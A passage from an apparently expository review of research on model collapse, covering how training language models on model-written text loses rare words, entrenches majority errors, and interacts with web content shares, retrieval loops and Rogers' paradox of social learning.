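Most or all of the training text in that experiment was new in every round, but on the web, old pages usually stay up when new ones appear. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares the two situations. The researchers trained small language models on simple children's stories and had each model write a new collection of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the loss on held-out original stories rose over the generations. When the new stories were added to the old ones, the loss stayed level or fell. Models trained on an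 equally large set of only new stories still got worse, though more slowly, so the size of the training set doesn't fully explain the difference. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the starting data, even when models wrote it.

In the die example, keeping the old data means weighting each new die by the list of all past rolls. A face that appeared in the first ten rolls stays on the list, and each new batch of rolls changes each face's share less than the batch before.

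Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove a similar result for linear models, which predict a number as a weighted sum of their inputs. If new data replace old data, each round adds the same amount of squared error, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate instead, the batch from round i is only one of i batches, so its random errors shift the next model 1/i as far and add 1/i² as much squared error. The total is proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, so it never exceeds about 1.64 times the error from the first round.

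Training on synthetic data can do harm even when the error is limited. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that accumulating synthetic data can still leave the final model worse than one trained only on real data. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment with images of faces, the error kept rising slowly even when data accumulated, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. Developers may also be unable to train on all the accumulated data. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and Dey found that performance declined gradually when each model trained on a fixed-size subset.

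The guarantee also depends on how the model learns. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero, but only under certain statistical assumptions. It also gives artificial examples in which those assumptions don't hold and collapse happens arbitrarily quickly.

### How serious is the threat?

In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue that the most alarming predictions rest on unrealistic assumptions. Existing web data remains available after a model is trained, and developers keep improving their filters and adding data. The research is also hard to summarise because 28 papers used eight definitions of model collapse. In one experiment on images of faces, error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called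 this collapse because error had increased, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the levelling off as support for their claim that accumulating data avoids collapse.

Schaeffer and colleagues also consider how long collapse would take. Even if each corpus replaced the last, more data would mean more rounds before sampling left only one outcome. Since there are around a quadrillion tokens of public text, they conclude that developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of this total collapse. But rare words can disappear much sooner, because a word's survival depends on how many times it occurs, not on the size of the corpus. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that rare data will be lost, but consider it unclear how much and how quickly.

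Jarvis and colleagues reply that the risk is greater for communities with little text of their own, because generated text can more easily outweigh a small body of human writing. If generated text also becomes cheap everywhere while human writing remains expensive to collect, smaller languages could end up with a higher share of generated text than English. This is plausible, but their test, which added GPT-2 text to samples of several languages, is preliminary. *Losing our Tail, Again* raises a similar concern about machine translation, which could make uncommon grammatical forms even rarer.

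Others argue that synthetic data can make a model worse without making it useless. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied regression, in which a model learns to predict numbers. They found that as little as 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving performance. Using this theory, Jarvis and colleagues calculate that a tenfold reduction in loss, which normally takes ten times as much data, would take a hundred times as much if 10% of the data were synthetic. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) also finds that training on a mixture of real and synthetic data leaves a lasting error, but shows that training in two stages avoids it.

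*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) objects to judging the danger by average error. Developers see the result of only one series of models, and an average over many possible series may be a poor guide to that result. In the die example, each face keeps its share when averaged across many series, yet every series ends with a die that always lands on the same face.

The largest experiment here covers only one round of copying. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased web pages and two thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Textbook-style text, which a model wrote from keywords and outlines, produced a notably higher loss than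 web pages when it made up all or two thirds of the data. A mixture with one third textbook-style text did help, at least with more than about 20 billion tokens of data. A likely reason is that a rephrased page retains much of what its human author knew, whereas a generated textbook contains little beyond what the model had already learned.

### Can chance alone predict what disappears?

Le tested the comparison with neutral drift using trigram models, which predict each word mainly from the two words before it. One series of models learned from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and another from Melville's *Moby-Dick*. Each generation trained on 30,000 words and punctuation marks, some produced by the previous model and the rest from newly drawn sentences of the book. Le then counted how many rare words (those outside the 1,000 most frequent) the training text still contained and compared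 that with the first generation.

To predict the results, Le replaced the model with random draws from the previous corpus's word counts and added the same share of fresh sentences. Le fitted no parameters to the results. The table shows Darwin's book after twelve generations.

| Fresh text in each generation | Rare words kept | Drift prediction | Rare words in the fresh text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
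| None | 20% | 20% | – |
| 10% | 49% | 49% | 15% |
| 30% | 75% | 75% | 40% |
| 50% | 86% | 86% | 60% |

The prediction was equally close for *Moby-Dick*, where the models kept 18%, 47%, 73% and 87%. For these simple models, sampling explains almost all of the loss of rare words.

A little fresh text has a large effect because its words persist in later generations. In Darwin's case, a 10% share of fresh text supplies only 15% of the rare words in each generation, but the models copy many of them for several more generations, so the training text also contains words from many earlier additions. When Le kept every earlier corpus, rare-word coverage did not fall.

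After ten generations without fresh text, OPT-125m's training text kept 59% of the rare Wikipedia words, more than the 33% predicted from drift. Each generation started from the same pretrained parameters, which held knowledge from a much larger corpus, so the model could produce a word even if its latest training text did not contain it.

Le checked this explanation using abstracts of research papers written after OPT's original training. One series of models restarted from the pretrained parameters in every generation, and the other continued from the previous generation's parameters. Both received 30% fresh text. Compared with models trained only on fresh text, the first series had an extra loss of 0.48 per rare word, which had levelled off, and the second had an extra loss of 0.83, which was still rising. The original parameters had evidently supplied the first series with rare knowledge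 in each generation.

Developers of the most advanced models generally train each new one from scratch, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, so they lack this reserve and depend more on keeping old text. The facts also stay fixed in these experiments. When facts do change, models can keep outdated answers as well as lose true ones.

### When filters make the loss worse

Developers usually filter generated text before training on it. Le tested several filters on trigram models that received no fresh text. When a filter was used, each model wrote twice as much text as the next one needed, and the filter kept half of it. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, measures how badly a model predicts human text. The figures are again for Darwin's book after twelve generations.

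| Sentences kept | Rare words kept | Perplexity compared with the first model |
|---|---|---|
| All, with no filter | 20% | 7.7 times |
| A random half | 20% | 7.7 times |
| Those the model itself found most probable | 24% | 7.9 times |
| Those a reference model found most probable | 2% | 11.2 times |
| Those sharing the most word sequences with human text | 3% | 107.5 times |
| Those favouring rare words | 56% | 12.3 times |

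The filter used a reference model trained on human text that Le had set aside for this purpose, but it still removed unusual words in every generation because they make a sentence less probable. Le describes this as conformist copying, because the filter selects text that resembles what is already common. The filter also left the models worse at predicting human text than discarding half the sentences at random would have.

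Using the model itself to select text did little harm with the trigram models but a great deal with OPT-125m. Keeping the half of the text to which OPT-125m assigned the highest probability preserved 5% of the rare words, while keeping a random half preserved 57%. Favouring rare words does not fully solve the problem, because it also preserves the mistakes around them.

Le applied these filters to wholly generated text in every generation, which is harsher than normal practice. Le cites another study in which selecting text for its similarity to human writing had little effect when the data also included human text. Developers' quality classifiers for web pages also favor text that resembles reference texts, so they could cause the same kind of loss, but this experiment does not show how much. Le did not test a filter that checks claims against the world, which would bring in new information,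 as critical social learning does.

### The learner's own leanings

Drift moves in random directions. If learners find some patterns more natural than others, that bias also pushes every series of learners in the same direction. Researchers study this as iterated learning, in which each learner's output becomes the next learner's evidence.

Suppose a language can form plurals by rule A or rule B, and every learner initially thinks A is 80% likely. Speakers follow their own rule 90% of the time and otherwise produce the other rule's form. Each learner hears one plural from the previous speaker, updates by Bayes' rule, and picks a rule at random using the updated probabilities. Hearing A's form raises the probability of A to 97%, while hearing B's form lowers it to 31%. If the first speaker uses B, the second adopts A with probability 37%, the third with 57% and the sixth with 77%. The probability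 approaches 80%, as it would if the first speaker had used A. If each learner heard more plurals, it would still approach 80%, but more slowly.

Guo, Wu and Yiu's *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) credits the general result to Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish, who proved in 2007 that chains of Bayesian learners converge on the learners' prior, which is what they believe before seeing any evidence. The original language doesn't affect where the chain ends. Ren and colleagues extended the argument to language models in 2024, showing that if a model learns from examples in its prompt roughly as a Bayesian would, repeated learning from its own output strengthens its initial biases.

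Guo and colleagues tested for such leanings in Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters. In each of ten generations, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained the original base model on them. Changes could therefore pass from one generation to the next only through the text.

In Llama 2's English text, the share of regular forms in a set of test verbs rose from 62% to 87%. The models replaced "wrung" with "wringed" by the third generation, while the much more common "went" mostly survived to the tenth. Regular forms also became more common in German and Turkish. Drift can explain why a rare form such as "wrung" disappears, but not why a form people hardly ever write replaces it. The models seem to have applied a rule learned from other verbs.

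Rare sentence patterns lost the most diversity. The rarest quarter kept 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Patterns that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions or "It was Mary who left", lasted about four generations on average, while basic sentence structures lasted almost nine.

Guo and colleagues measured how consistently the models used similar structures for sentences with similar meanings. The score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 in three generations, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. It followed the same pattern when the starting text was already highly regular, so the early rise did not come just from removing irregularities. The theory of iterated learning attributes this pattern to conflicting pressures for language to be easy to learn and useful for communication. The first pressure makes language more orderly initially, but without the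 second, language eventually loses useful distinctions.

A filter could meet some of that need. Guo and colleagues had a larger model score each passage on whether the model could answer questions from it, whether the passage contradicted itself, and whether its meaning survived a summary. Keeping the best 70% left the score at 0.48 after ten generations, compared with 0.33 for a random 70%. This filter selected text that conveyed something, unlike Le's most damaging filters, which favored text that looked familiar.

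The experiment only partly isolates the models' leanings, because the models wrote at a temperature of 0.8 and never used their least probable tokens, and both settings favour common language. When the researchers lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.5, the score peaked in the second generation instead of the fourth.

*Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* finds that iterated learning in simplified neural networks can settle on orderly data instead of continuing to deteriorate. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that copying might even remove false information, because there are many ways to be wrong and no single one should dominate. This could work for scattered mistakes, but not for a coherent error that already has many copies or is easy for models to learn.

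A model's leanings can also affect which parts of a story survive retelling. In 2023, researchers ran five preregistered experiments in which ChatGPT-3 repeatedly retold stories, each time starting from the previous version. Like people, the model favoured content that was negative, social or threatening, that fitted gender stereotypes, or that contradicted what people expect of living things. The researchers suggest that it learned these preferences from text in which such content is common. None of these qualities makes a story more accurate. A false warning that bats get tangled in people's hair would probably survive more retellings than a correct description of bats' eyes.

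## Can model-written text make a common error permanent?

Chance can remove a true answer from a corpus as easily as a false one, but a preference for common answers always favors the majority. If models give the majority answer more often than it appears in their training text, and people publish the results, each new corpus contains a larger majority than the last. New text written by people counteracts this, because people keep giving each answer at their own rate.

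### An illustrative model

The following model is invented, but it shows when fresh text is enough. Let q be the share of passages on a question that give the true answer. People write a fraction f of the next corpus, and a share p of their passages are right. A language model trained on the current corpus writes the rest, and gives the true answer with probability g(q), where g is the conformity formula. The true answer's share of the next corpus is

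q′ = f·p + (1 − f)·g(q)

At a temperature of 1, g(q) equals q, and the gap between q and p shrinks by the fraction f in each round. Even if people write only 10% of the text, the gap halves about every seven rounds, and the corpus eventually becomes as accurate as the people who write the fresh text.

At a temperature of 0.5, the strength of conformity is 2. Suppose people write half the text, the model writes the other half, and 40% of people give the true answer. The true answer's share of the corpus falls to 25% and stays there, because the model then gives the true answer 10% of the time, and 25% is the average of 40% and 10%. If 60% of people give the true answer, its share rises to 75%. The corpus exaggerates the majority's share, but it still changes when people change their minds.

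When people write only 10% of the text, however, the outcome depends on how common the true answer is in the corpus at the start. If 40% of people are right and the true answer starts at 40% of the corpus, its share falls to 32%, 20%, 9% and 5% in successive rounds, then settles at about 4%. If it starts at 60%, with still only 40% of people right, its share rises to about 94%. The table gives the resting points for a strength of 2.

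| Fresh text | Share of fresh text that is right | Where the true answer settles | Starting share needed for the higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 25% | – |
| 50% | 60% | 75% | – |
| 10% | 40% | 4% or 94% | 51% |
| 10% | 60% | 6% or 96% | 49% |
| 10% | 100% | 11% or 100% | 44% |

An error that has reached the lower resting point is entrenched. If researchers publish a correction and the share of new human text that is right rises from 40% to 60%, the true answer's share of the corpus rises only from 4% to 6%. Even if all new human text is right, that share levels off at 11%. At this strength, people who all agree on the truth can displace the error only if they write more than about 17% of the text.

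Entrenchment protects truths in the same way. If 60% of fresh text repeats a myth, the true answer stays at 94% in a corpus where it already had a clear majority.

Keeping old text prevents much of the loss of rare words that sampling causes, but it only delays this outcome. The corpus still moves towards whatever its newest text contains, so the resting points stay the same. If people write 10% of new text and are right 40% of the time, the true answer's share falls from 40% to about 15% by the time the corpus has grown tenfold.

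The result depends heavily on whether the strength of conformity is above 1. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied models whose outputs become later training data. They tested image classification, labelling the roles of people and objects in pictures, and text generation. Bias grew less when a model's outputs behaved like samples from its training data, as they do at a temperature of 1. Chatbot outputs are often more concentrated than that, because further training makes many models overconfident at any temperature.

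### How much of the web do models write?

The largest measurement is *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It estimated that models had written or edited text on about 24% of pages in August 2026. The share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

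Programs that detect model-written text make many mistakes, so the raw count of flagged pages needs correcting. Visokay and colleagues measured false alarms on pages from before 2022, nearly all of which people must have written. Their main detector flagged 4.5% of those in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. On labelled test texts from outside its training data, it caught about 72.5% of fully model-written English but only 36.3% of model-written text in other languages.

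In a simplified version of the correction, if the detector flags 27% of English pages, subtracting the 4.5% false alarm rate leaves 22.5 points. Dividing that by the difference between the two rates, 72.5 − 4.5, gives an estimate of 33%. The real calculation combined two detectors for English and allowed the error rates to vary with the kind of page.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, used the same archive and main detector but found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English pages. They did not correct for missed text, but this probably can't explain the whole gap. If their detector caught 72.5% of model-written pages, the corrected figure would still be only about 14%. The two teams also set different thresholds. According to Pew Research Center's account of its method, the detector flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT,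 so Pew's threshold was stricter and probably caused the detector to miss more model-written pages.

New pages contain much more model-written text than old ones. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled English websites by the date the Internet Archive first saved them.

| Measurement | Pages counted | Written or edited by a model |
|---|---|---|
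| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026, dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English sites, by mid-2025 | 35% |

If models write 24% of the text, the other 76% is fresh. With a strength of 2 and people who are right 40% of the time, the illustrative model then settles at 36% correct, so the error gains only four percentage points. A second resting point appears only when fresh text falls below about a third of the total, which means models must write more than about two-thirds. Even by the highest of these estimates, their share of the web as a whole is well below that.

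But the relevant share is the share among passages on a particular question, which may differ greatly from the average. Visokay and colleagues estimate that models wrote or edited text on 29.5% of pages on .com sites, compared with about 6% on .edu and .gov sites. Their estimate was 11.6% for the most heavily linked sites and 27.5% for the least linked, which include small businesses and personal pages. There could be far less fresh text on a question that only commercial sites discuss than on a question in biology.

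Detectors also don't measure exactly the quantity used in the illustrative model. They count a page as model-written if a chatbot polished a person's draft, although the facts may be fresh, and as human-written if a person asked a chatbot for the facts and then wrote the page themselves.

### Can developers keep this text out?

Favouring reputable sites should lower the share of model-written text, since universities and governments publish less of it. Most developers don't disclose their training data, so it is hard to know how much model-written text they deliberately remove. They also have a reason to keep some, because web pages rephrased by a model can make training faster.

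*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) proposes screening whole batches of text before training. The program measures how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly rare word sequences thin out, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. It then calculates how much the batch differs from a reference sample written before chatbots were common. A simple threshold flagged clean text four times as often as intended, and correcting this required a separate set of clean text. Legal, clinical and programming text is a particular concern because it is naturally repetitive.

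Small experiments did not show that removing text flagged as model-written improved a model's accuracy, and removing too much threw away human writing. The method also cannot check facts. It would discard a model's correct explanation and keep a person's false one, which could reduce the true answer's share of the training data.

### Several models, and people in between

The illustrative model includes only one language model, whereas the web contains text from many companies' models. A mix of models weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. If half of the generated text came from models that copy in proportion to frequency and half from models with a strength of 2, there would still be two resting points with 10% fresh text, at about 8% and 87%.

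Different models can also become more alike when they read the same text. In *LLM Web Dynamics*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) gave models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral a shared pool of 20 posts about cryptocurrencies. In each round, every model read a random half of the pool, answered a question about Bitcoin's prospects in one sentence, and added an answer to the pool. After 60 rounds, the distance between the three models' answers had fallen from about 20 to about 5, and the answers were nearly identical in meaning. By then, model-written posts made up 90% of the pool, because only the models' answers had been added. The experiment covers one question and three fairly small models.

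People's choices about which model outputs to publish can introduce a bias even at a temperature of 1. Suppose people write half the text and are right 60% of the time, but are twice as likely to publish a model's false answer as its true one, perhaps because the false one makes a better story. The true answer then settles at 44% of the corpus instead of 60%. If people write only 10% of the text, it settles at about 11%.

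Checking has the opposite effect. In the earlier case, with 10% fresh text, a strength of 2 and people who are right 40% of the time, the true answer was stuck at 4%. If editors correct one in six of the model's false passages before publishing them, and leave the true ones alone, the lower resting point disappears and the true answer eventually rises to about 94%. This works so well because checking acts on the 90% of text that would otherwise repeat the error. Editors who share the misconception would instead replace correct answers with false ones.

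Le cites simulations by Collins and colleagues that suggest checking plays a similar role. In the simulations, learning from an AI system raised a population's average success only when people could override the system and learn for themselves when copying it didn't work.

Human selection can also respond to where text comes from. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (Han, 2026) describes research by Yakura and colleagues on "delve", a word that early versions of ChatGPT heavily overused. People used it more in speech after ChatGPT's release, then less in several kinds of podcast. They may have begun to avoid it because it sounded like AI, or they may have encountered it less because newer models used it less by then. Readers can learn to recognise an overused word, but the wording of a false statement about bats may not suggest that a chatbot wrote it.

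### Do answers become narrower, or less accurate?

Dolezal and colleagues tested the public's fears about model-written text on their samples of new websites. In months when models wrote more of the sampled pages, the pages were more similar to each other in meaning. Across the whole period, the average similarity between two model-written or model-assisted pages was 33% higher than between two human-written ones. The researchers found no significant link between the amount of model-written text and the rate of false claims.

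This is somewhat reassuring, but the accuracy test was small. Fifty people each checked claims from five articles, so the study covered fewer than eight articles a month on average. It could easily have missed a moderate rise in errors. It also measured false claims of every kind, so a popular misconception could have spread while other mistakes became rarer.

Models can give much less varied answers than people do. Han cites a study by Park and colleagues in which repeated runs of GPT-3.5 gave the same or almost the same answer to some psychological survey questions on which people differed widely. Some of those answers changed sharply when the researchers reversed the order of the choices, so the repeated answers did not always reflect a stable view. Han also cites a study in which access to AI ideas improved some measures of individual writers' stories but made the stories more alike.

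In 2024, Andrew Peterson modelled what happens when people rely on such answers. He called the result knowledge collapse, which he defined as a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to humans (quoted in *Narrowing the Horizon*, 2026). People in his model can learn by traditional methods or use an AI system whose answers stay close to the centre of what is known. The distance between public knowledge and the truth runs from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. In the results reproduced in *The Danger of AI-Generated Information*, the distance after nine generations was 0.09 when AI cost the same as other methods, 0.22 when it was 20% cheaper and 0.40 when it was half the price.

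Peterson's model describes the loss of unusual knowledge, not the spread of a false majority answer. If the common answer is right, people can lose much rare knowledge and still answer the common question correctly. People in his model can also seek out unusual sources when they think it is worth the effort, which limits the loss.

*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) examines another model of knowledge collapse, in which AI replaces human effort without replenishing the shared knowledge that effort used to produce. Its main objection is that the model's conclusion depends on how much people reduce their effort when AI helps them, which nobody had measured for the model. It also questions the assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge.

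### How users and models can reinforce each other

Models can also learn from what their users tell them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows how this could make a whole population confident in a false belief. In its mathematical model, one AI system and N − 1 users estimate an unknown number. Each user repeatedly measures the number with random error, tells the AI their current estimate, and hears the AI's estimate in return. The AI discounts each user's confidence by a factor λ₁, and users discount the AI's by λ₂.

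The trouble is double counting. The AI's estimate already includes what a user told it, but the user treats it as independent evidence, becomes more confident, and reports this confidence back to the AI. One unit of confidence in the AI adds λ₂ to each user's confidence, and all the users together then return

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

units to the AI. If the product is 1 or less, everyone's estimate eventually converges on the truth. If it is above 1, confidence grows faster than new measurements can correct it, and early random errors never average out. With 100 users, it is enough for both factors to be above 0.1.

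Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each person less weight in a larger group, so a chatbot with millions of users does not automatically meet the condition. Their theorem also sets no minimum size for the lasting error, so if the early measurements are good, the population may settle on a number very close to the true one.

They then simulated the process with 100 copies of a small GPT model, which had opinions on topics such as population decline. Another copy summarised these opinions and presented the summary as expert advice. On all four topics, the group converged on an extreme position. The copies received no new evidence, so nothing could have corrected a mistake.

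The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed about 740,000 conversations with ChatGPT models and measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were. On moral, political and religious subjects, variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downward when the service switched to new versions of the models. But when the researchers followed individual frequent users, only two of six measures showed a significant effect. They call this early evidence, because other changes over time could also explain the drops. The conversations can't show whether users came to believe anything false.

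### Models that find their own articles

A feedback loop can form without training a new model, because many chatbots search the web before they answer and can retrieve an article based on an earlier answer within days of its publication. Druck and Smith (2026) simulated this in *RAG Collapse* with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, using 1,019 questions such as which restaurants in a city are best.

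They gave a model web pages that a commercial AI system had cited for a question, and collected ten answers. The model then expanded one or more of the answers into articles. They added these articles to the model's sources or replaced some of its sources with them, and repeated the process for up to 30 rounds. They counted the answers as collapsed when all ten named the same things or, for more general questions, when all the pairs they checked were paraphrases. By this test, 79.6% of 1,528 simulations collapsed. A control run without the model's own articles did not collapse.

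In one set of simulations, 3% of the questions that asked for a list had collapsed at the start. After Druck and Smith replaced just one of the five to ten sources with the model's own article, 23% had collapsed.

The model cited its own articles 38.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for other AI-written pages and 7.4% for human ones. Its own articles were better organised and answered the question more directly, but their advantage was still about 26 percentage points after allowing for eight measures of quality. AI authorship alone made no difference. Druck and Smith haven't established whether the advantage arises because the articles match the model's style or because they match the answers it would give.

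These simulations used a temperature of 1, at which the illustrative model has no entrenchment. They differ from that model because a searching model gives some sources far more weight than others, rather than sampling them in proportion to their number. Once something appears in about half of ten sources, nearly every answer includes it. Which answer survives depends partly on chance. Repeated runs of the same question ended with different lists, and items that were in every initial answer still disappeared 7% to 10% of the time.

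The simulations show that a few pages can matter much more than their share of the web suggests. They don't show that search would entrench a myth about bats, because they leave out the human articles that would continue to appear and exclude questions with a single factual answer. Druck and Smith estimate that AI wrote all or part of 42.7% of the pages ChatGPT cited for their questions in June 2026, up from 38.9% in January, but they can't tell how many of these pages came from ChatGPT's own answers.

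### How a scanning mistake entered language models

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" does not describe any real technique. One source seems to be a 1959 article on bacteria, printed in two columns, with "vegetative" in one column and "electron microscopy" beside it in the other. When someone digitised the article, the software read across the columns. The phrase later appeared in papers by Iranian researchers, probably through a separate human error, because the Persian words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

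In 2025, Aaron Snoswell and colleagues at Queensland University of Technology gave language models passages from the affected papers to complete. GPT-3 and some later models produced the false phrase, but the older GPT-2 did not. The researchers concluded that the models had most likely learned it from Common Crawl. By then the phrase had appeared in about 20 papers.

Text-recognition software and human authors therefore created the error, and language models learned to repeat it. It is harder to establish whether models then put it into new papers. Some authors may have used a chatbot to write or translate their work, but others could have copied the phrase from earlier papers or made the same Persian mistake.

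Models could learn the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", even though "scanning electron microscopy" is far more common, because it was the usual continuation in a few unusual contexts where hardly any text contradicted it. Since people noticed the mistake, journals have corrected or retracted some of the papers that contain it, and articles explaining it have given later models text that contradicts it.

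## What happens when facts change and people ask the model instead of finding out?

People corrected "vegetative electron microscopy" because a few of them traced its origin. Asking a chatbot is much easier than investigating, so people may investigate less as chatbots improve. This matters most for facts that change, because a model can reproduce its training text perfectly and still give an answer that was true when it was written but is now false.

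### Rogers' paradox

*Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers, 1988) challenged the common argument that if natural selection gave people the ability to learn from each other, this ability must make them better off on average. Rogers tested the argument on an imaginary species, the snerdwump. Some snerdwumps learn directly from their environment, for example by trying unfamiliar foods and risking poison. Others copy a member of the previous generation.

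People answering questions face the same choice between finding out and copying. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. Finding out always gives the current truth but subtracts c from the score, leaving 1 − c. Copying a random person from the previous generation subtracts nothing. Each fact changes with probability u from one generation to the next, and old answers never become true again.

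In an example with u = 0.1 and c = 0.2, the facts have a 10% chance of changing each generation, and finding out lowers the benefit of a right answer from 1 to 0.8. If nearly everyone finds out, a copied answer was right a generation ago and has a 90% chance of still being right. Copying then yields an average benefit of 0.9, compared with 0.8 for finding out, so copying spreads. As it spreads, more people copy from others who also copied, and the answers get older. If only 10% of people find out, copied answers are right 47% of the time, and finding out yields the greater benefit.

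Let x be the share of people who find out, and a the probability that a copied answer is right. The person who supplied the answer either found out, and was certainly right, or copied, and was right with probability a. The fact must also have stayed the same since then, so in the long run

a = (1 − u)(x + (1 − x)a)

Copying stops spreading when it pays the same as finding out, which means a = 1 − c. Putting this into the equation and solving for x gives

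x = u(1 − c) / ((1 − u)c)

In the example, 44% of people must keep finding out the facts for themselves, and copied answers are right 80% of the time. Rogers' own version has two environments and two behaviours, but it gives the same share of people finding out for themselves when copying carries no penalty.

| Cost of finding out, c | Copied answers that are right | Share who find out, u = 1% | u = 5% | u = 10% |
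|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 47% | everyone |
| 0.2 | 80% | 4% | 21% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1% | 5% | 11% |

Paradoxically, everyone ends up with a payoff of 1 − c, where c is the effort of finding out, just as they would if copying were impossible. The losses from stale answers cancel out the effort that copiers save. When facts change faster, more people find out for themselves, so copied answers are no less accurate in the long run. Copied answers are least accurate where finding out takes the most effort.

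### Adding an AI system

A language model that copies by frequency is much like the random person whom others copy in Rogers' model, except that everyone can copy the language model at once. In *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025) simulated 1,000 people in a world where the best behaviour had a 1% chance of changing at each step. People who learned for themselves took a small penalty and succeeded about two thirds of the time. The others copied either a random person or an AI system, without a penalty. After each step, the AI system's knowledge became the average of the population's. People who knew the best behaviour were more likely to survive, and newcomers inherited the survivors' ways of learning.

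In the long run, about 58% of the population knew the best behaviour, the same as when everyone had to learn alone. The result did not change when Collins and colleagues made copying other people harder or less reliable, which made the AI system more attractive. The AI system added no new information and only gave people another easy way to copy.

Blocking the AI system whenever it was likely to be less useful than learning alone made people rely on it much less, but did not increase the population's knowledge. The population knew less when the AI system was updated too rarely, especially if the world changed quickly, but very frequent updates added little.

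### Ways out of the paradox

Rogers' model assumes that each individual either always copies or always learns alone. *Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) added critical social learners, who copy first and learn alone only if the copied answer fails. They always do better than pure copiers and usually better than individuals who learn alone. Once critical social learning is common, the other strategies don't replace it unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment changes very often, or copying takes much more effort than learning alone. Critical social learning also raised the population's knowledge in Collins and colleagues' simulation, though by less when the world changed rapidly.

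Le adds a cost v for checking an answer. If everyone checks, everyone ends up with the truth, so in the example a copied answer is wrong only when the fact has just changed, which happens 10% of the time. With v = 0.02, people earn on average

1 − 0.02 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.96

compared with 0.8 in Rogers' model. Everyone keeps checking as long as v is below 0.08. Above that, some people copy without checking, and the average falls. At 0.16, which is c(1 − c), checking no longer beats simply finding out, and the paradox returns.

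The calculation assumes that checking always exposes a wrong answer. Running a program may reveal that it uses a discontinued function, but someone who repeats an old population figure may never find out that it is wrong.

Reliance on AI could also make people worse at finding things out for themselves. In another simulation by Collins and colleagues, people's chance of succeeding alone fell by a tenth each time they learned from the AI system. Even a population of critical learners then ended up knowing less. When people could also copy each other, which carried a larger penalty but did not weaken their skills, they shifted towards that and the population's knowledge stayed high.

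Other solutions also involve choosing between ways of learning. *Resolving Rogers' Paradox with Specialized Hybrid Learners* finds that copying can benefit a whole population if its members combine it with individual learning and can specialise. *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) resolves a variant of the paradox with a program that steers learners towards the strategies worth using.

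### Models in a world of changing facts

Le tested whether stale answers build up in real language models, using 2,000 fictional people who each lived in one of 50 cities. Fresh text gave their current homes in sentences such as "X took the train back to Y". It mentioned 200 people hundreds of times per corpus, 800 a few times, and the other 1,000 about once. Between generations, each person moved with probability u. Le trained OPT-125m for ten generations on a mixture of fresh text and text from the previous model. Le again compared series in which each generation started from the pretrained parameters with series in which each started from the previous model's parameters.

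The table shows the results with 30% fresh text, averaged over the last five generations. Models that received only fresh text were right 52% to 55% of the time at every rate of change.

| Chance that each person moves | Restarted: correct | Restarted: stale | Inherited: correct | Inherited: stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19% | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| 5% | 20% | 2% | 55% | 5% |
| 10% | 18% | 3% | 50% | 8% |
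| 20% | 15% | 5% | 40% | 14% |
| 40% | 12% | 8% | 28% | 21% |

When nobody moved, models with inherited parameters outperformed those trained only on fresh text, because each added information from its own training text to what it had inherited. When people moved often, the inherited parameters also held many outdated addresses, and accuracy fell to about half that of the models trained only on fresh text.

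Inheriting was still better than restarting at every rate of change, although its lead shrank from 46 percentage points to 16. The ratio of stale to correct answers was also similar in the two designs. At the fastest rate, there were about two stale answers for every three correct ones with restarting, and three for every four with inheriting. The models that inherited parameters therefore seem to have given more stale answers mainly because they retained more information overall.

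Le predicted the results for restarted models with a version of Rogers' equation that allows for imperfect copying:
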